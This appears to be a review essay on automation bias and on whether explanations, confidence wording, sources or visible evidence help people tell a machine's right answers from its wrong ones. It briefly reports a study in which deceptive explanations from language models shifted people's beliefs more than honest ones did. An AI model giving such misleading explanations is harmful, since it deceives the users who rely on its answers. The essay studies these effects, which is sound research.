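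A different way of counting gives a much smaller number. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all estimates made with AI. That 7% is not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%. Rosbach and colleagues divided by every estimate made with AI, and counted only cases in which the expert had been right beforehand. Shaw and Nave divided by the occasions when someone consulted a chatbot that was wrong, without knowing what the person would have answered alone.

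Experts can also make too little use of good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

### Is it because the advice comes from a machine?

People may follow wrong advice from anyone. To test whether machines have a special influence, researchers can give everyone the same advice but tell some people it came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

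Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether 80 pictures of faces were real or synthetic. Each picture came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. People who were told the predictions came from an AI system agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones and 30.5 of the 40 right ones. People who were told they came from humans agreed with an average of 16.7 and 30.2, which was not significantly different.

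People agreed with the advice more often when it was right, and Pearson and colleagues conclude from this that they used it strategically. But people who can judge faces will agree with right advice more often even if they ignore it. In an earlier study, people without advice were right about 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones by judging the faces themselves. Compared with this, the AI advice changed about four answers for the better and five for the worse, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged at 66%.

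*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that it can matter whether people think an error came from a person or an AI system, but only for one kind of error. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making the 5 too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark.

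When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

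The effect is small in practice. The harsh mark was 3 points from the fair one, and teachers corrected about half of that error whichever label they saw. The extra deference was clearest among younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers. One of the researchers calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, but in the paper Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimates for some groups overlap. They suggest that a strict mark makes an AI grader seem more competent. That explanation is tentative, since they asked about competence only after teachers had chosen a mark, and teachers still rated the AI grader as less able than the human one.

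Klingbeil and colleagues found a much stronger effect in another experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's past choices. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they were given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The influence of an AI label depends on the task, as does people's preference for AI or human advice.

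### Is it irrational to defer to a source that is usually right?

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and people used it as they did in Study 1, they would get about 69% of the questions right, compared with 46% without it. The chatbot would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

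People who consult a chatbot might even be rejecting its advice too often. In Study 1, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, overriding it improves the score only when that ratio is above 4 to 1. At the Study 1 rates, participants who consulted such a chatbot would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

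Jovchevski and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, which they regard as a form of negligence when the stakes are high, people follow a machine's advice without looking at the available evidence against it. In the strong kind, people have seen that evidence and follow the advice anyway.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who rightly doubt their own judgement can still be wrong to defer to a machine. In their example, a loan officer tentatively thinks that a small-business applicant with an irregular income will repay, but a scoring system labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this pattern of income, but defers to it because it has usually been right. The officer's low confidence doesn't justify deferring, because they have a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

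The example shows that a good general record does not justify ignoring evidence about the case at hand, but not that most people who follow wrong advice are biased, since participants in the chatbot experiments rarely had information like the loan officer's. Jovchevski and colleagues also judge whether trust is excessive partly by whether the decisions turn out to be correct, so they risk calling sensible reliance excessive when the machine happens to fail. In the pathology experiment, deferring spoiled 38 estimates and improved 29, so the experts would have done better on those occasions to keep their own answers. If deferring had improved 38 and spoiled 29, it would have been a good policy despite the 29 errors.

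Jovchevski and colleagues' other arguments do not depend on the system's accuracy. If a radiologist believes a nodule is suspicious but discharges the patient because the system classifies it as benign, the radiologist is acting against their own belief, which Jovchevski and colleagues consider a failure of self-government. They admit that this doesn't apply to someone who is unsure and has thought about why the system deserves more trust. They also argue that when a decision could gravely harm someone, the person making it owes a justification based on the facts of that case. It is not enough that the system is usually right, because then there would be little point in having a human make the decision.

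This gives a doctor a good reason to look at the scan before accepting the result. It is a weaker reason to overrule a system that is much more accurate than the doctor, since the patient also has an interest in the correct diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot check, and that human intervention may even be undesirable in such cases.

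### From planted errors to everyday ones

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that wrong advice can cause wrong decisions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how often the machine would be wrong. Half of the advice was wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments and in Pearson's, and nearly all of it in Marcoccia's. If a chatbot instead answered 2% of questions wrongly, and people followed 80% of those wrong answers, they would act on a wrong answer for 1.6% of their questions.

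The 80% rate may not hold in everyday use either. People check less when errors are rare, so they might follow a larger share of the wrong answers from a more reliable machine. But outside the study, people can often search elsewhere, ask a colleague or notice later that an answer doesn't work, while Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. The rate could also rise or fall as people become familiar with a machine, and a single session cannot measure that change.

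It also matters how hard the error is to detect. A careful person could catch the chatbot's mistakes on Shaw and Nave's questions with simple arithmetic, and the Greek teachers could count the correct answers on a list. A strong model's mistakes are more likely to come on questions that its users also find hard, so they may not know enough to reject the answer. They then have to judge it by other signs, such as how fluent or confident it sounds.

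## What makes an answer seem trustworthy when its workings are hidden?

People can judge another person's answer partly by how it is delivered. Someone who explains a subject in detail without hesitating usually knows it, because detail is hard to produce without knowledge. A language model can produce the same detail and assurance whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Length and fluency

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw trivia questions, and others saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, on which people without training do little better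 than guessing.

The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, a number that users normally don't see. They scored both by pairing right answers with wrong ones and measuring how often the right answer had the higher number. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

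People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the size of that error is hard to interpret. The researchers chose questions of widely varying difficulty, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so even someone who knew a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. People's low score for telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because the wide range of difficulty should have made that task easier.

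In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across all the models, a bare statement of the answer took about nine. People rated both right and wrong answers as more likely to be correct when the explanations were longer. But they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both cases, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

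Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write convincing explanations for wrong answers. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people prefer detailed replies. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, so it tends to produce text that fits that answer. The experiments did not test either idea.

These models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old. Current models are right more often, which should reduce the overestimate, but an answer's length is probably still no better a guide to its accuracy. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of generated answers, one objectively better than the other, and did not always trust the better one more. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that earlier experiments found users also tend to trust answers with references, even when the sources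 are irrelevant or do not exist.

### How sure the machine sounds

The second experiment also varied the opening words of each explanation, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, people's estimates rose with each increase in stated certainty.

It makes sense to take such words at face value if they match the chance that the answer is right. To test the effect of such a match, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates in which the wording happened to fit the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, as they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better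 one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

Unlike wording that varies with each answer, a general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone pick out the bad ones. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which concerned health information, people who saw risk warnings trusted language models less, but they were about as confident as everyone else in deciding when to use one (3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.97). Lower trust is an improvement if people trusted the models too much.

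### A human manner

People credited computer programs with understanding long before large language models. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program that searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence by a rule attached to that keyword and reassembled the pieces into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could reply "How long have you been unhappy?" IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts how students and colleagues confided in this program of about 200 lines, and felt close to it even after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing. Weizenbaum concluded that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

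These were informal observations, and confiding in a program is different from believing what it says. ELIZA mostly asked questions, so it made few claims for its users to believe.

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of experiments and argues that people apply social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers without thinking. One of the best-known experiments, from 1994, tested politeness. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and praised its own teaching as it marked their answers. The students then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. Their average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if they did not want to criticize the computer directly.

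That comparison had only ten students in each group, so its result may have been partly chance. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts, and the average rating was 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, but also raises the possibility that people now assume networked computers share what they type, and so are polite to both.

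Modern chatbots are a harder test, because they can be much more human-like than a 1990s desktop computer. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with different versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally with emojis, varied its reply speed and showed warmth. The least human-like one was neutral and factual. Participants then played a trust game, deciding how many points to give the chatbot in the hope of getting a share back.

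People rated the warmer version as more human-like and wrote more to it, but they entrusted almost the same number of points to both. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, which the researchers think may be why trust did not change. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less in one version of it. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

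The result is evidence against the idea that a name and a friendly tone are enough to make people trust a machine. It doesn't show whether fluency matters, because even the plainest version held a fluent conversation. The conversations were also about everyday topics such as food, so little depended on whether the chatbot was right.

### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation might also persuade people just by being offered. The classic evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic", after the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

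| Share of people who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a reason when little is at stake, and to its content when complying takes effort.

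Popular accounts often leave out the second row. The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the rise from 60% to 93% is a rise from nine people to 14. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that across both sizes of favour, 37.5% agreed with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. By that count, the empty reason worked less well than the real one. Gelman also calculates that the empty reason helped 33 percentage points more with small favours than with big ones, but the standard error was 19 points, so chance could account for much of the gap.

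*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports three similar studies at copying machines. People were less willing to let someone go first if the reason given was "because I don't want to wait" than if it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the reason. Two of the studies also failed to reproduce the 1978 result, although Folkes used different wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true but a much weaker claim than the one that made the 1978 experiment famous.

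In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter their age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

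All ten people given real explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine of the ten given placebic explanations, but only two of the ten given no explanation agreed. Four people in each of the two groups given explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the third group did.

The difference in stated trust is large even for such small groups. The difference in choices is less certain, because a split at least as uneven as four to none between two groups of ten would happen about 9% of the time if explanations had no effect. The placebic text also contained a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

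Other experiments found that poor explanations reduced trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people watch a system classify images and give reasons for its labels. People underestimated the system's accuracy when the reasons made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none.

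One way to reconcile these results is that an empty reason gives the reader nothing to disagree with. People who are told that an algorithm takes their weight into account have no grounds to dispute it. But anyone can see that a system has highlighted the wrong part of a picture, and many people have opinions about Eurovision songs that an explanation might contradict. If so, the most persuasive bad explanations will be either vacuous or about something the reader doesn't know. Language models are good at producing the second sort. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

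### Mistaking an explanation for understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People rated themselves lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work. Many discovered that they knew what a lock does and what its parts look like, but not how turning the key moves the bolt. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for things like the plots of films, probably because people retell plots often enough to know whether they can.

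They suggested several reasons for the illusion. When people can see a device's parts, they feel that they have the mechanism in their heads, although they are only looking at it. People also mistake a rough account, such as "the key opens the lock", for a detailed one. And because people rarely have to explain how a device works, they seldom find out that they can't.

The same applies to people reading a machine's explanation. Each sentence makes sense, so they assume they could reproduce the explanation because they can follow it easily. In the nutrition experiment, eight of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm had processed the data and reached its results, compared with six of the ten given real explanations. The groups are too small for that difference to mean much, but the eight had learned almost nothing about the algorithm. If Eiband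 and colleagues had asked them to write out how the app chose a lunch, or to predict what it would recommend for someone else, they would probably have lowered their ratings, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) extend the argument to researchers, warning that scientists who use AI tools may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. For example, a laboratory might have a network that accurately predicts which molecules will bind to a protein. Its staff would have good reason to trust the predictions, and could easily feel that they also know why the molecules bind. Messeri and Crockett add that scientists may come to favour questions that AI tools can address and think they are exploring every possibility, or may see the tools as free of any point of view.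 Their argument is about risks, and measuring how common the illusion is among scientists would take something like Rozenblit and Keil's method, with researchers rating their understanding of a result before and after explaining it without the tool.

### Accepting an answer despite doubts

The cues so far make an answer more believable, but people also accept answers they don't particularly believe, because checking takes too long. Whether a check saves time depends on how long it takes and how likely an error is. Someone may therefore check an answer when that takes a minute but accept it unchecked when checking would take an hour, even though they trust the machine equally in both cases.

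Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias, with 19,774 participants, and concluded that trust is central to the bias but does not fully explain it. In one of the experiments, on dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. In another, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it anyway. Romeo and Conti argue that people sometimes over-rely on machines to save mental effort, and that the work of verifying an answer matters as much as attitudes to the machine.

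Several of the reviewed experiments support this. People who had less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion were more influenced by it. In a study of hiring, 93 participants chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. They checked its recommendations more thoroughly if they had learned about its possible errors, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision made no significant difference. They checked less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single overall score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not significantly worse, so less checking does not always do harm.

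*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports the most direct test, five studies in which people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They over-relied on it more when the mazes were harder to solve unaided, and less when its explanation made a mistake easy to spot or when a correct answer earned them more money. People seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. This might also explain why people who enjoy effortful thinking followed fewer wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, since they mind the effort of checking less.

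If people rely on answers because checking them is hard, making people more suspicious may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for asking a language model about research papers. It split each answer into separate claims and showed the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change. Doubt does lead some people to check when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, people who trusted the AI system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One said they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

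### Does hiding the workings raise or lower trust?

Romeo and Conti note that people tend to lose trust in complex systems because they struggle to follow what the systems are doing. People often say they want explanations, and users of a nutrition app trusted it least when it gave none.

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which people trusted algorithms' recommendations without any account of how they worked. Hidden workings can even make a machine seem more reliable. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, 150 senior executives overestimated the reliability of AI investment advice because it seemed objective. A bare number shows none of the guesses and compromises behind it, whereas a human adviser might mention a few. When researchers revealed more, as in the PaperTrail and image-classification experiments, people sometimes trusted the system less.

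Much of this conflict goes away if we ask what people would see if the workings were visible. Telling users that an app counted calories reassures them, and showing them that a classifier highlights the wrong part of a picture alarms them. Hiding the workings therefore makes people trust a good system less, and a bad one more, than they would if they could see inside. But what people see is often a poor guide to whether a system is good. In the image-classification experiment, people underestimated the system because its reasons looked strange to them, even though they had seen how often it was right.

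## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people catch a machine's mistakes, since a user could reject an answer if the reasons for it made no sense. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw a program's answers and explanations made better decisions than people who worked alone.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that the machine in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a program's help, but the program alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations might have raised people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the program more often.

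Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

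On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to agree with the AI, which raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong.

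The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified one, people who saw highlighted words did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

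### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Highlighted words are a crude kind of explanation. A language model can write out a full argument for its answer, and many models also produce a reasoning trace, a long passage of intermediate text, before answering. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such texts help people who cannot work out the answer themselves.

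The researchers recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They were randomly assigned to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against it.

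| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

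False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The figures for wrong answers can be checked against other figures in the paper. Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted equals twice the overall acceptance rate, minus the share of right answers accepted. With the paper's separate figures for right answers, this formula gives about 54%, 53%, 52%, 57% and 47%, in the order of the table.

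People who saw a full reasoning trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers almost exactly as often. This doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which describes both traces and justifications as persuasive but not informative because they make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. That description is fair for justifications, although they increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4.

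The group that saw only the answer did worst on the paper's own measure of false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited every group from the same population. They also write in the abstract that arguments for and against were the only explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw full traces made just as many correct judgements. People who saw the two-sided arguments did accept wrong answers least often, which matters more if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

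Even these comparisons are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments is about that size, so it could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with traces is more convincing, at about twice its standard error. But each person made several judgements, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The paper's main text gives no significance tests.

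Bansal and colleagues had already tried something similar with about 100 people in each group. In one version, the AI highlighted evidence for both possible answers. In another, it did so only when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these low-confidence cases, but neither version made them significantly more accurate overall.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the justifications and 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model had written the justifications afterwards, so these could not describe how the first model had worked. People who found them helpful may have overestimated how well they understood the AI, as in the illusion of explanatory depth.

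People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). A confusing trace may have been a useful sign that the model was struggling. A user who asks only for explanations that feel helpful could lose that sign.

### More persuasive writing

A language model can also make the same case in a neutral or a forceful style. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person, such as their education, along with a model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw no explanation, and the others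 saw one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to increase reliance the most, but only the neutral ones reliably increased it compared with showing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. People who saw them also took longer to decide.

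The researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was smaller when they saw explanations. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This matches what Bansal and colleagues found, but an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one.

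Any explanation may have had little to add. The model's explanation of why a student would pass relied on facts the participant could already see in the table, such as weekly study time. These facts don't settle whether the student passed, so careful readers could agree with every sentence of the explanation and still have no way to tell whether the prediction was right.

### Explaining doubt and showing the evidence

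An explanation might be more useful if it told people why an answer could be wrong. *Show me the evidence* tested this with 208 people who assessed a model's verdicts on factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

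People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither, but these differences were not significant. The explanations of uncertainty also seem to have made people slightly less likely to use right verdicts, so they may have made people more cautious in general. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment, so its correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance comes from these 208 people too.

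The explanations did change how much evidence people read. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some people apparently treated an explanation as a summary that saved them from reading the documents. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if a summary were misleading. The researchers think that access to the evidence prevented the overreliance seen in other studies. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group had the evidence.

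In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without links to sources. They gave 308 people eight questions each, all with two possible answers, along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Some of the chatbot's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

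The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with the chatbot. The last two, calculated from those rates, show how often people would answer correctly if the chatbot were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when chatbot right | Agreed when chatbot wrong | Score if chatbot right 50% of the time | Score if chatbot right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
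| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But if the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would score higher with an explanation than with sources alone, because there would be few errors to catch. Someone who agreed with every answer would score 90%. An explanation can therefore improve people's scores without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

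Some of the chatbot's explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

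Most people did not open the sources either; 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% for those without sources. By these figures, a little over half of the benefit came from the quarter of cases in which someone clicked. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may have contributed less. Some participants also treated a missing source as a warning sign, which would not help them with a chatbot that always gives sources. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, and false or irrelevant sources might have made wrong answers more convincing.

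*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared evidence and explanations more directly. Participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages a search tool retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. They were also quick with the explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

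### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offers a reason why explanations often fail. In earlier experiments, checking an explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, but to check that list, a person has to estimate the calories in every ingredient. The researchers predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance if they made checking much easier than doing the task.

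One study used mazes, each with four possible exits, to test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes, where people could easily find the way out themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares across, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. A reduction was also expected in medium-sized mazes, but none was found.

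The form of the explanation also mattered. Some people saw the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The list contained everything needed to check the answer, but these people over-relied on the AI about as much as those who saw no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after passing through a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of over-reliance may not be zero, but the result suggests that people reject wrong answers when they can see the error at a glance.

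Fok and Weld argue more broadly that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A maze suits this well because finding a path may require an exhaustive search, while checking one only requires following it. Many problems in computer science have this property. For example, it can be very hard to decide whether the points in a large network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection.

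To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either did alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that people could verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three tasks, people did just as well without the explanations. Two of the three were from Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

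Fok and Weld already knew the results of the published studies they were sorting. Whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of judgement, so it would be easy to put the successful studies in that group without meaning to. The newer experiments are a fairer test of the pattern.

### How well the verifiability account fits

Marusich and colleagues' results fit the account well. Nobody can verify from a table of facts that a particular student will pass, so the account predicts that better writing will not help, and it didn't. The account also explains why retrieved passages were more useful than a model's explanation in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. A reader can tell from a passage whether the document supports an answer, while a model's explanation is another claim to check.

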